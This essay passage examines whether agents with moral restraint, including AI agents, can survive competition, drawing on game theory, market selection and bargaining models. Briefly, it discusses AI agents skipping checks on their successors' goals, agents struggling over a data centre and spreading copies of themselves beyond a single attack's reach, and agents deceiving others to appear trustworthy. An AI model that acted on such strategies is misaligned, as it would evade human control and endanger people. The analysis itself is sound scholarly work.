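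### What agreement can cure

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values can compete at all, and he distinguishes two problems that writers often conflate. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than an available agreement would. For example, two armies may stockpile weapons against each other although both would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Since neither side wants this waste, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better ways of bargaining and making commitments could end it. He worries more about cases where one side's values make it a weaker competitor, which leaves the stronger side with no reason to make an agreement.

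In a small example, two agents compete for 100 star systems. An agent that races burns part of every system it reaches as fuel. It reaches 70 systems if the other agent doesn't race.

| What the two agents do | Systems the agent reaches | What it has left if racing burns 20% | What it has left if racing burns 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The agent races and its rival goes slowly | 70 | 56 | 14 |
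| The agent goes slowly and its rival races | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose that both agents want to use the systems and that racing burns 20 per cent of what the racer captures. If the other agent goes slowly, racing yields 56 rather than 50. If the other races, racing yields 40 rather than 30. So both race and end up with 40 each, when an enforceable agreement to go slowly would give them 50 each.

Now replace the rival with an agent that wants only to expand quickly and has no use for what it burns. An agreement to go slowly would take away the thing it wants and give it nothing in return. The permissive agent's best reply is still to race, so it keeps up, but a fifth of its systems go up in smoke. If racing burns 80 per cent, keeping up is pointless. The permissive agent would have 10 systems left if it raced and has 30 if it doesn't, so it lets the rival take the other 70. It could have copied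 the rival's strategy and had every right to, but copying would have destroyed what it was competing for. (Two agents that both wanted the systems would never race at that price.)

In *Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast podcast interview, Carlsmith adds that an agent that minds the waste of a race also has a weaker bargaining position. It has a reason to avoid the race that its rival lacks, so its threat to join in is less convincing.

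### Advantages that agreement cannot remove

Valuing growth for its own sake is only one of the advantages on Carlsmith's list. Agents that value growth this way have an advantage over any agent that wants resources to use for something else, whether that agent has latitude, constraints or neither. An impartial maximizer and an AI that wants paperclips therefore face the same disadvantage as a permissive agent.

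Constraints can put an agent at a disadvantage, because a rival that will lie, cheat and steal has strategies that a constrained agent can't copy. An agent with latitude but no constraints is permitted to copy them, up to the limit set by M. The rival's advantage over a constrained agent is uncertain, though, because the rival may have constraints of its own. Carlsmith conceded this to a questioner at the talk, saying that if a bad value system also refuses to lie, refusing to lie no longer distinguishes it from a good one.

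Some strategies might be bad in themselves. The most efficient political regime, for example, might be one that exploits its workers, as Carlsmith suggests to ForeCast. A constraint against exploitation would rule that regime out whatever it gained. An agent that has latitude but no such constraint would weigh the gains against the harm. Suppose a harsh regime brings in 100 but causes suffering that the agent counts as a loss of 60, while a milder regime brings in 70 and harms nobody. The harsh regime is worth 40 to the agent, so it picks the milder one and falls 30 behind a rival that doesn't care about the suffering. If the milder regime brought in only 30, the agent would choose the harsh one too. The success of liberal societies suggests that decent regimes are also efficient, but Carlsmith seems right that a hundred years or so is too short a trial to settle the question.

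Good agents may also have dependants to protect, most obviously biological humans, who need air, food and defended places to live. A rival made entirely of machines doesn't have to spend resources on this. The agent's latitude doesn't permit it to abandon people, since that would harm them by far more than M times what the agent would save. It may abandon some people only if the resources saved would do more good later, and in that case an impartial maximizer would do the same. How much this disadvantage matters depends on whether the resources needed grow. Looking after a fixed number of people takes a roughly fixed amount, which doesn't drive the agent's share towards zero.

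Rivals might also gain by not caring what their successors value. Suppose an AI agent needs 20 days to build an improved version of itself and another 10 to check that the new version has the same goals. In 360 days it gets through 12 generations, while a rival that skips the checks gets through 18. Shulman had thought that computers would resist unwanted change much better than animals do, because they can compare redundant copies and correct errors. Those methods protect copies, but they can't show whether a redesigned successor has kept the old goals.

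Every agent that wants something definite in the distant future has to make these checks on its successors, but an agent permitted not to maximize might need less checking. An AI that wants exactly one kind of paperclip can't tolerate a successor that wants another kind, while a permissive agent can accept a successor that cares about roughly the same things. An agent with constraints has more to verify, because it must make sure that its successor will still obey each prohibition when doing so means giving up a lot.

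Haste is the remaining item that bears on restraint. An agent that doesn't stop to think may run a strategy that it would itself condemn on reflection, and get ahead by doing so. If the prize goes to whoever moves first, a permissive agent may act on a quick judgement, since it doesn't have to find the best act every time. It has this over an impartial maximizer. An agent that will not deceive anyone has to know whether a contract is deceptive before it signs, and may lose the contract while it reads. (Carlsmith also mentions that some values may be easier than others to persuade people of, which could favour either side.)

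He admits that the exercise is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever conceivable value system good values would handle worst, and the real world may never produce it. The talk offers thought experiments and no measurements, so it doesn't show how large any of these advantages would be. But of everything on the list, only the constraint against lying and cheating is a clear case of restraint itself causing the loss. The other losses arise because the agent wants something other than growth, and most maximizers would face them too.

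### From "may compete" to "will compete"

A permissive agent may not do everything it is free to do, because an agent that is content with enough may not want more. Slote's wisher asked only for enough money to live comfortably. He was free to ask for a fortune, but it didn't appeal to him.

Even a content agent has a reason to compete, because somebody might take what it has. ForeCast's interviewer imagines a group of people who garden, enjoy life and produce just enough to keep living this way. They share the Earth with an industrial swarm that wants only to grow, and they eventually lose. Shrewder gardeners would put off gardening and build factories until they could claim and defend some territory. Carlsmith accepts that gardeners who don't do this lose because of a strategic mistake, not because of their values. He worries about the cases on his list, in which good strategy isn't enough.

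An agent that matches a rival's growth rate keeps the relative share it had when it began matching, but it doesn't recover what it had already lost. Suppose that a content agent and a resource maximizer each hold 1,000 units, and that the content agent is safe as long as it has at least a third of what the maximizer has. The content agent stops growing, while the maximizer grows by 10 per cent a year. The content agent stays safe for about eleven and a half years. After that it has to grow by 10 per cent every year just to stay at a third, and it can't let its growth slow unless the maximizer slows down. If it had started sooner, it would have kept some slack. The freedom to compete in full therefore helps most when an agent uses it before it seems necessary, which a content agent is unlikely to do.

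An AI agent that works for somebody can compete only as hard as its instructions allow. Wei Dai raised this objection to Christiano's approach to AI safety, in which the AI respects its user's short-term preferences. A user may fail to understand a rival's subtle strategy, and an AI that defers to that user won't copy it. Christiano replied that he meant broad preferences, such as a wish to acquire influence that the user can use later, and that the AI people deploy would learn from an even more capable AI that can identify which resources are worth having. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples had been much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment. The argument that an AI can compete by copying its rivals gets weaker as its instructions get narrower, because an agent told only to book appointments has no mandate to copy anybody's strategy.

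An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by competing in full and never stopping. Shulman's civilisation knows when to start spending because the reachable universe runs out. A market has no such end, and at any point a rival that is still reinvesting will gain on an agent that has begun to spend. An agent that waits until it can spend without risk may therefore never spend.

An agent that always postpones using its latitude looks like a maximizer from the outside. If two agents have made the same trades for fifty years, their records can't show which of them plans to build clinics one day. Their designers might know, or might find out by examining how the agents work inside, but customers and competitors have only the records. The delay also defeats the purpose for anyone who wanted a permissive agent because it would leave some gains to others, since the agent leaves them nothing while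 it postpones.

An agent that is free to hold back could make its difference from a maximizer visible by announcing a stopping rule, such as reinvesting everything until it holds 1,000 units and then spending all its returns. Others could check whether it follows the rule. But its rivals would also learn exactly when it will stop growing, and a rival that wants what it has could plan for that point.

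### Dividing resources by trade

An agent satisfied with limited resources may not need to outgrow one that always wants more, because the two can make a deal that suits both. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is about how good the future could become if people never agree about what is valuable. In one of its examples, two groups divide the accessible universe. One is satisfied with a small part, and the other turns all the remaining galaxies into a utilitarian's ideal world. Each group gets a future very close to the best possible by its own standards, and a small minority might secure such a deal through trade.

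For example, suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and a content agent holds 200 while an insatiable one holds 800. The content agent wants 100 units and has no use for more, while the insatiable agent values every unit equally. If they fight, the fight destroys 100 units and the winner takes the other 900. Each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. The content agent has a 20 per cent chance of getting the 100 units it wants, so its expected value from fighting is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The insatiable agent's is 0.8 × 900 = 720.

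Any division that gives the content agent between 20 and 280 units is better for both than fighting. A standard way to pick one is Nash bargaining, which chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the content agent receives x units, up to 100, that product is

(x − 20) × (280 − x),

which rises all the way to x = 100. Beyond 100 the content agent gains nothing more and the insatiable agent keeps losing, so the bargain settles at 100 and 900. The content agent gives up half its holdings and gets everything it wanted. Between two insatiable agents with the same holdings, the same method gives 230 and 770. They gain only what the fight would have destroyed, because there is no difference in what they want to exploit.

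Forethought reaches the same conclusion for moral views that value resources without limit. It expects people who hold such views to gain little from trading with each other, unless they can create what the essay calls a hybrid good, which serves both sides at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom, for instance, might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. People with similar views can have less room for such deals than people with dissimilar ones. For example, two people who want to worship different gods compete for the same temples, and either might strike a better deal with an environmentalist.

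Trade can also work where Carlsmith's kind of coordination fails. A rival that loves growth will not agree to stop burning galaxies, but it might agree to spare one small region if it is left free to use the rest. An agent that is satisfied with little can accept that deal. This gives it an advantage over an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people, which would have to give up most of what it cares about.

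The deal is weakest after it is made, because the content agent has given up its surplus, which was also its means of defence, in return for a promise. A growth-loving rival would break the promise as soon as it gained by doing so. So would an impartial maximizer that had found a better use for the last 100 units, since it breaks promises whenever doing so brings more good. Forethought hopes that superintelligent AI will make iron-clad contracts possible, but Carlsmith says on ForeCast that the ability to make lasting, stable commitments is not at all obvious from a technical point of view. Without such contracts, the content agent would be wise to keep enough to defend its 100 units, so it would want more than 100 after all.

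The timing of a bargain matters too, because agents may become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Forethought points out that many people have strong wants that a modest amount would satisfy and weaker wants that are unlimited. If they bargained now, they might get most of what they want in exchange for little. Once they were very rich, they would already have met their modest wants and would have only the unlimited ones left to bargain over. An AI agent that wants 100 units for its clinic, and would also quite like a second and a third, is easy to satisfy while it has 50 units and hard to satisfy once it has 5,000.

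## Markets: which firms and investors survive

Economists have long applied a version of the selection argument to firms, called the market selection hypothesis. Firms that run out of money close, so if firms that do not maximize profit lose ground to firms that do, only profit maximizers will be left after enough years. Economists wanted the hypothesis partly to defend their models, which assume that every firm maximizes profit, although studies in the 1930s and 1940s had found that many managers set prices by routine.

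In Armen Alchian's 1950 version of the argument, a firm survives if it makes a profit, whether by calculation or by luck, and it only has to do better than its actual competitors. This is a weaker claim than the usual summary of it. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes him as saying that the award in a race goes to the relatively fastest, "even if all the competitors loaf". Stephen Enke argued a year later that when competition is intense, only firms at or near the best possible result can cover their costs. Milton Friedman made the argument famous in 1953, writing that a business whose behaviour fits informed profit maximization will gain resources to expand, while any other business tends to lose resources and can last only on outside money.

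The HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* recounts an early objection from Edith Penrose, who asked where competition would come from if managers were not seeking profit. Alchian replied that selection acts on realized profits, whatever the managers intended. On his view, a firm that doesn't maximize is at no disadvantage until a rival that does enters its market.

The hypothesis does hold under some conditions. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, models an industry in which firms choose their output at random rather than by calculation. One firm enters in each period, never changes its output, and leaves when its accumulated wealth falls below zero. As firms enter, prices fall and fewer firms cover their costs. Eventually, the only survivors are firms that have the best technology, face the most favourable demand and happen to produce the profit-maximizing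 amount. A firm that maximizes profit with a poor technology still fails. The proof requires firms to be tiny relative to the market, entry costs to be low and the process to run for a long time. In such a market the best possible firm barely breaks even, so a firm that gives up any profit makes a loss.

### Why a profit maximizer can be certain to fail

Unlike Luo's firms, the firm in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) has good and bad years of its own. It starts with a stock of capital y, and its yearly earnings are random, with an average of m and a variance of s. The manager can pay money out to the owners but can't ask for it back, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

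Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected present value of a firm's payouts to its owners, so a payment counts for less the later it comes. They don't define it as earnings because the best policy would then be never to pay anything out, which keeps the firm alive longest but leaves the owners with nothing. A firm that maximizes profit in their sense aims to pay its owners, preferably soon.

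When a firm has little capital, a unit of capital kept in the firm is worth more than a unit paid out, because it makes a run of losses less likely to ruin the firm and so protects all later payouts. The more capital the firm has, the less protection another unit adds. At some level, which Dutta and Radner call b*, a unit is worth the same inside the firm as outside. The profit maximizer pays out nothing while capital is below b* and immediately pays out any capital above it.

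Its capital therefore never stays above b*. Whenever the firm is at b*, there is some chance that a string of losses will wipe out its capital before it recovers. The chance may be tiny, but the firm faces it repeatedly, so it eventually fails. Dutta and Radner prove that this happens with probability 1 and in finite expected time.

A firm that pays out a steady amount w each year, smaller than its average earnings m, may escape. Its capital tends to grow, so the longer it lasts, the further it gets from zero. The probability that it never fails is

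1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s).

For example, if a firm starts with 100, earns 10 a year on average with a standard deviation of 20 (so s is 400), and discounts later payouts at 5 per cent a year, then b* is about 84.

| What the firm pays out | Chance of never failing | Present value of payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 0 |
| 5 a year | 92% | 96 |
| 8 a year | 63% | 142 |
| Everything above 84 | 0 | 216 |

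The profit maximizer is worth by far the most to its owners, but it is the only one of the four that is sure to fail, though with these numbers it lasts about 121 years on average.

Firms that don't maximize profit can still attract investors if, as Dutta and Radner think, firms normally differ in how productive they are. Investors then get the return that the weakest funded firm can just manage, and better firms can pay that without maximizing profit. Only profit maximizers would ever start up if the market return were as high as the best firm could offer. If investors who put up 100 require payouts worth 140, the firm in the example can satisfy them by paying 8 a year and still have a 63 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

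New firms keep entering, which determines the long-run mix of firms. Profit maximizers survive for a finite time on average, so their number levels off, while immortal firms accumulate. Suppose ten profit maximizers and one immortal firm enter every year. If profit maximizers last 121 years on average, their number settles at about 1,210, and the immortal firms catch up after about 1,200 years. The profit maximizers' share then keeps falling towards zero, but few markets keep the same rules for that long.

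### What failure means for the owners

Dutta and Radner count firms rather than wealth, and the two measures can give very different results. In a related model they mention, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, firms that aim to survive come to dominate in number, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. A firm's failure also doesn't necessarily ruin its owners. By the time a profit maximizer closes, its owners have usually taken out a great deal of money, which they can put into another firm. Someone who deploys AI agents might likewise have each one maximize profit, collect the proceeds and replace it when it fails.

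The payouts are also what cause the firm to fail. A resource maximizer would keep its earnings, so it belongs in the first row of the table, with the best chance of survival. A permissive agent that spends money on its own projects resembles a firm that pays its owners. It can last if it regularly spends less than it earns, but the resource maximizer is still more likely to survive. Dutta and Radner's result counts against the hypothesis about profit but only weakly supports restraint.

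Several features of real markets would change the result. The basic model leaves out takeovers. A manager who piles up capital invites one, and Dutta and Radner expect the threat to limit hoarding unless takeovers are expensive. A profit maximizer that can raise new capital after every disaster may survive indefinitely, but if each rescue costs more than the last, its backers will eventually scrap it. The hypothesis holds in full in one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no profit-seeking investor would then accept less than the best return. AI agents come closer to this case than factories do, because a company can copy a successful agent in minutes, though it can't copy the agent's customers as quickly.

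### People who keep too much cash

Managers may also care about survival for its own sake. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave subjects a cash account that behaved like Dutta and Radner's firm. At the start of each of 40 periods, a subject set a ceiling for the account. The balance then moved up or down at random five times a second, slightly more often up, and the subject received any excess over the ceiling. If the balance hit zero, the account was bankrupt for the rest of the period. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account was lost. Subjects earned money only from withdrawals, which they kept even if they went bankrupt.

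The profit-maximizing ceiling was 7 in both versions of the game. In one version, an account with that ceiling usually survived, and subjects moved decisively towards it. In the other, such an account survived only 15 per cent of the time, and subjects kept holding far more cash than would have maximized their earnings.

Ordinary caution doesn't explain this. Oprea's *Supplement* to the paper (2014) points out that the cash at risk is the cash left in the account, which is lost if the balance falls or the period ends. Someone who only wanted to be sure of earning something would withdraw everything at once and go bankrupt. In another test, each subject ran four accounts at a time, so that at least one would survive in about 80 per cent of periods if the subject used the best ceiling. The median ceiling was still 23, well above the best ceiling of 10.84 and close to the 24.5 chosen by people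 with a single account.

Subjects in the experiment had no competitors, and those who went bankrupt got a new account in the next period. The experiment therefore measures a preference for survival, but it can't show whether that preference would be an advantage in a market. It does make one of Dutta and Radner's assumptions more plausible, that some firms will depart from profit maximization in ways that help them survive.

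### When firms affect each other's prices

Dutta and Radner's firms compete for investors but not for customers. When a few large firms share a market, each firm's sales affect the price they all receive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm can then give up some profit in a way that hurts its profit-maximizing rivals more than itself. This makes the firm less likely to survive than it would have been, but more likely to survive than its rivals. Schaffer calls this spiteful behaviour.

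Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. If each firm chooses the best response to the other, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. Now one of them sells 40 units.

| What one firm sells, while its rival sells 30 | Its profit | Its rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 900 | 900 |
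| 40 | 800 | 600 |

Selling ten units more or ten fewer than the profit-maximizing amount costs the firm 100. Selling ten more also lowers the rival's profit by 300, while selling ten fewer raises it by 300. If the rival then cuts its own sales to 25, its best response to the extra sales, it earns 625 and the aggressive firm earns 1,000. So a firm can win by departing from profit maximization, but here it wins by selling more, which hurts its rival. (Customers gain from the lower price. When the firms sell 40 and 30 units, customers are better off by 650 and the two firms together are worse off by 400, so an impartial maximizer might sell the extra ten units out of benevolence.) None of this works in a market with thousands of small sellers, because no single seller can affect the price.

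Prices can also undermine the hypothesis when no firm is trying to hurt another. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, study firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Each has one owner, who decides how much of the revenue to reinvest and how much to consume. If two owners are equally patient, a profit-maximizing firm drives out one that consistently earns a lower return, as Friedman expected. If they aren't, survival depends on the firm's return multiplied by its owner's patience. Suppose an efficient firm earns 12 per cent and its owner reinvests 94 per cent of the revenue, while a mediocre firm earns 10 per cent and its owner reinvests 97 per cent. The efficient firm grows by 5.3 per cent a period and the mediocre one by 6.7 per cent, so the efficient firm's share shrinks towards zero. Dutta and Radner's profit maximizer fails for a related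 reason, because too much money leaves the business.

Equal patience doesn't guarantee that the most efficient firms survive, either. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same input into two goods.

| Firm | Good x from one unit of input | Good y from one unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 1 and 2 together can make more of both goods than firm 3 or firm 4 can from the same input, so an efficient economy would use only firms 1 and 2. But when customers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, firm 1 makes a heavy loss if it grows too large, because the excess of good x makes its price collapse. Firm 2 then expands too far, and the same thing happens to good y. In simulations with such customers, the swings never die down, and eventually only the two inefficient firms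 are left. Even a newcomer that has firm 1's technology and starts with a third of all the capital loses that capital. Firms 3 and 4 each make a larger share of their second good than firms 1 and 2 do, which probably cushions them against the swings.

Blume and Easley add that if firms 1 and 2 merged, the combined firm would drive out the other two, because it would balance the two kinds of production itself. The failure therefore comes from a lack of coordination between firms that each do the best they can with their own technology.

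### The quantity that selection rewards

The question is simpler for investors, because they differ mainly in how much they save and how they bet. For example, a gambler might be able to bet any part of her wealth, as often as she likes, on a coin that lands her way 60 per cent of the time. She gains the amount she staked if she wins and loses it if she doesn't.

She maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything in every round. On average this multiplies her wealth by 1.2 a round, or by about 38 over 20 rounds. But the probability that she has anything left after 20 rounds is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 27,000. The average is still 38 because in that rare case she ends up with more than a million times her starting wealth.

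A gambler who stakes a fraction f of her wealth has a typical growth rate per round of

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f),

since over many rounds she wins about 60 per cent of her bets. The best stake is 20 per cent.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
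| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 20% | certain ruin in the end | 0 |

Gamblers know this as the Kelly rule, after J. L. Kelly's 1956 paper. It is also the best policy for someone with logarithmic utility, who gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of her wealth. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn 2003) offers a proof that a population with any other attitude to risk will almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility.

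In a stock market, the odds an investor faces depend on other people's trades, because those trades set the prices. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that selection still favors the rule whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate. According to their later survey, an investor does best by this measure if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and spreads her investments in proportion to the true probabilities of events. If only one investor follows the best rule, she eventually owns everything. Rational investors with other preferences can lose to investors whose rules would not be rational under any preferences.

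Attitudes to risk matter less in some markets. If traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event, total wealth is bounded and everyone is equally patient, the survey reports that survival depends only on how accurate traders' beliefs are. Each trader gives up wealth in futures she thinks impossible in exchange for wealth in futures she thinks possible, so whoever is right ends up with the wealth in the future that happens. Cautious traders survive by adjusting how much they save. If some claims aren't for sale, optimists may bid prices so high that well-informed traders choose to consume more now and save less, which is the right choice given their own preferences and beliefs but drives them out of the market.

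So selection favors the agents whose invested resources grow fastest in the long run, not those with the highest expected wealth or the highest profit in Dutta and Radner's sense. An agent that maximizes its expected money loses to a careful permissive one almost every time. An impartial maximizer faces the same danger if each extra unit of money would do as much good as the last, because it then has a reason to stake everything.

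A large group of agents can break this rule by pooling its winnings. If a million agents each stake everything on separate coins and divide the total winnings equally after every round, the group's wealth grows by very nearly 20 per cent a round with almost no risk of ruin. A company that runs many copies of an AI agent could come close to this if the copies don't all fail together. But copies of the same model may well make the same mistake on the same day, and the company would then face the same risk of ruin as a single agent.

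How close a single agent with latitude comes to the best growth rate depends on how it uses that latitude. If the best stake is 20 per cent of wealth, an agent that stakes 18 per cent and starts with the same wealth as a rival that bets perfectly would typically still have 47 per cent of their joint wealth after 500 rounds. If it staked 10 per cent, it would have about 7 per cent. If it bet perfectly but spent 1 per cent of its wealth on its own projects every round, it would have less than 1 per cent.

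## Conflict and bargaining: when restraint loses and when it pays

Restraint has mixed results in the standard model of conflict, although one might expect it to do worst there because rivals can seize each other's assets. In a market, a firm that holds back loses sales, but its competitors can't take its machines.

### Hawks and doves

The biologist John Maynard Smith developed the hawk-dove game in the 1970s, building on work with George Price, to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In the game, two animals compete for a prize worth 20. A hawk always fights. A dove shares the prize with another dove and gives way to a hawk. When two hawks fight, the loser suffers an injury worth −40. Each wins half the time, so a hawk's average payoff against another hawk is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 40 = −10.

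| | Earns against a hawk | Earns against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 20 |
| Dove | 0 | 10 |

If nearly everyone is a dove, a hawk earns about 20 per meeting and doves earn about 10, so hawks spread. If nearly everyone is a hawk, hawks earn about −10 and doves about 0, so doves spread. When hawks make up a share h of the population, a hawk averages 20 − 30h and a dove 10 − 10h. The two averages are equal at h = 1/2, where selection settles. Both kinds then average 5, half what they would earn if everyone were a dove.

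The share of hawks generally settles at the prize divided by the cost of losing a fight. Hawks take over completely only when the prize exceeds that cost. With a prize of 50 and the same cost of 40, two hawks earn 5 each on average, while a dove facing a hawk still earns nothing, so being a hawk is better whatever the opponent does.

A resource maximizer fights only when fighting is to its advantage, whereas a hawk always fights. In a population that is half hawks, the maximizer would do equally well by fighting or giving way. A permissive agent may fight, so it differs from a dove, which always gives way. The dove is closer to an agent constrained not to fight, and even that agent survives as long as the losses from fights exceed the gains.

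A permissive agent could behave like Maynard Smith and Price's third type, the retaliator, which shares with anyone who shares and fights back against anyone who attacks. Retaliators do well only where they are already common. They earn 10 when they meet each other, while a lone hawk among them earns −10, so hawks can't spread. But a lone retaliator in a population of half hawks and half doves earns 0 while everyone else earns 5, so it can't spread either.

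Even then, doves can undermine retaliators. Without hawks, doves and retaliators both earn 10, so the share of doves can drift upward. Once doves make up more than two-thirds of the population, a hawk earns more than 10, so hawks come back.

### Final defeats and first strikes

A dove that gives way in this game loses only the prize and can go on to its next meeting. In a war over territory or a struggle for control of a data centre, an agent that gives way may lose everything it has. Suppose a dove that gives way to a hawk now earns −40, the same as the loser of a fight, while a hawk that meets another hawk still earns −10. Hawks then do better against both kinds of opponent, so selection leaves only hawks, earning −10 each, although a population of doves would earn 10 each.

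The philosopher Mintoff describes the same choice for people without a government, who must decide whether to give up their right to use force. If your neighbour keeps that right, you are much better off if you both stay armed and fear each other than if you alone disarm. Restraint can still survive if it is conditional. Retaliators earn 10 among themselves even when giving way is ruinous, and a hawk that attacks a retaliator still loses on average.

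Retaliation only deters if the retaliator can still fight after the first blow. If a surprise attack on a retaliator succeeds with probability w, the attacker earns an average of 20w − 40(1 − w), or 60w − 40. When w is above 5/6, this is more than the 10 it would earn by sharing, so retaliators no longer keep hawks out. Hawks then do better than retaliators against every opponent, and an agent that waits for others to attack first will lose. To protect itself, such an agent would need to lower w, which it might do with better defences or by keeping copies of itself in places that a single attack can't reach.

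If the winner of each fight also takes what the loser had, hawks can do badly when measured by survivors and well when measured by resources. Imagine 1,024 equal hawks that fight to the death in pairs, with the winners fighting again. Only one survives all ten rounds, so each hawk's chance of surviving is about one in a thousand. But the survivor holds everything the fighting didn't destroy, and it is now hundreds of times stronger than a dove that stayed out of the fighting.

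### Gauthier's case for keeping agreements

Restraint would be safer if agents could agree to it and trust each other to comply. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even purely self-interested agents have reason to become trustworthy. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves its own aims, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer keeps a fair agreement when it expects the other side to do the same, even if it would gain more by breaking it. With anyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximizer.

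(Gauthier's constraint differs from an ordinary moral one because the agent adopts it for its own advantage and owes it only to those who reciprocate. But like a ban on lying, it rules out acts that would pay.)

Suppose two agents can each keep or break an agreement. If one breaks it and the other keeps it, the one that breaks it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both keep it, each gets u′. If both break it, or make no agreement, each gets u″, which is less than u′ but more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each agent gets more by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, yet both prefer u′ to u″.

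Now let agents meet at random. Three more quantities matter:

- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer takes a straightforward one for a cooperator, while the straightforward one sees what it is dealing with and exploits it.

An agent gets u″ whenever no cooperation or exploitation takes place. A constrained maximizer meets one of its own kind with probability r, and with probability p they gain an extra u′ − u″ each. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and with probability q it then loses u″. It can therefore expect

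u″ + rp(u′ − u″) − (1 − r)qu″.

A straightforward maximizer gains only when it exploits a constrained one, so it can expect

u″ + rq(1 − u″).

The constrained maximizer does better if the first amount is larger. Subtracting u″ from both sides and dividing by rq(u′ − u″) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u″)/(u′ − u″) + (1 − r)u″/[r(u′ − u″)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a cooperator with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the danger of meeting an exploiter, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. With u′ = 2/3, u″ = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must exceed 3. If constrained maximizers recognize each other 60 per cent of the time, exploiters must fool them less than 20 per cent of the time.

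| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

Like retaliators, constrained maximizers do well once they are common but struggle when they are rare. If p/q is 6, they spread when they make up more than a fifth of the population and decline when they make up less. This calculation assumes that agents meet at random. A few constrained maximizers would do much better if they could seek each other out.

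In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) objects that Gauthier's argument works at most for a single actor entering a population that follows fixed rules and doesn't choose strategically. That is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that rational agents would all choose to be constrained. It matters less for selection, which doesn't require anyone to choose. The formula compares the payoffs of two fixed types, and the type with the higher payoff spreads.

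Parfit (2001) raises an objection that does carry over. People are admitted to agreements if they are trustworthy, but they would do even better if they only appeared trustworthy and broke promises whenever it benefited them. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, because others can read their intentions, though imperfectly. Better deception raises q in the formula. If deceivers passed as cooperators as often as cooperators recognized each other, p/q would be 1, and constrained maximizers would lose at every value of r, because the first term on the right is always more than 1.

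*Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, adds that once a constrained maximizer has reached an agreement with another, it is rational for it to become a straightforward maximizer. A person may find it hard to change character halfway through a deal, but an AI agent might need only a new instruction from its owner.

Gauthier's argument also gives no reason for restraint towards anyone with nothing to offer. He accepted that animals, for example, fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. If trading with a weak neighbour brings in 4 and robbing it brings in 5 at no risk, a constrained maximizer will rob it, unless others would then refuse to deal with the robber. So even if AI agents learned to keep their word to each other, this might do little to protect people, for much the same reason that Hendrycks doubted AIs would trade favours with us.

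### A conscience that shows

In his 1987 paper *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?*, the economist Robert Frank argued that a self-interested person could be better off with a conscience, even though it sometimes costs him money. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating has less to gain from it. If other people can see that he has a conscience, perhaps because he blushes, they will trust him with deals that nobody can police.

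Some cheats survive because judging other people takes effort. Multiplying the payoffs in Gauthier's example by six gives each side 4 for cooperating and 2 for no agreement, while exploiting someone earns 6 and being exploited earns 0. If an honest agent can reliably find another honest one by giving up 1 to inspect possible partners, it earns 4 − 1 = 3. If it instead trusts whoever comes along, it earns 4h on average, where h is the share of agents that are honest.

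Inspection is worthwhile when fewer than three-quarters of agents are honest. Honest agents then pair off and earn 3, while cheats can deal only with each other and earn 2, so honesty spreads. Above three-quarters, honest agents stop inspecting. When 80 per cent of agents are honest, a trusting agent earns 3.2 on average and a cheat earns 5.2, so cheating spreads. The population settles at three honest agents for every cheat. If inspection reduced an agent's payoff by only 0.4, it would settle at nine for every cheat.

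### When the wrong aim earns more

A person with a conscience cares about something besides his actual payoff. *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), by Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, generalizes this point by separating an agent's actual payoff, which determines whether its type spreads, from the aim that guides its choices. The paper shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting the aim, some degree of distortion raises the agent's actual payoff because it changes how opponents behave. Selection therefore doesn't lead to a population of agents that maximize their actual payoffs.

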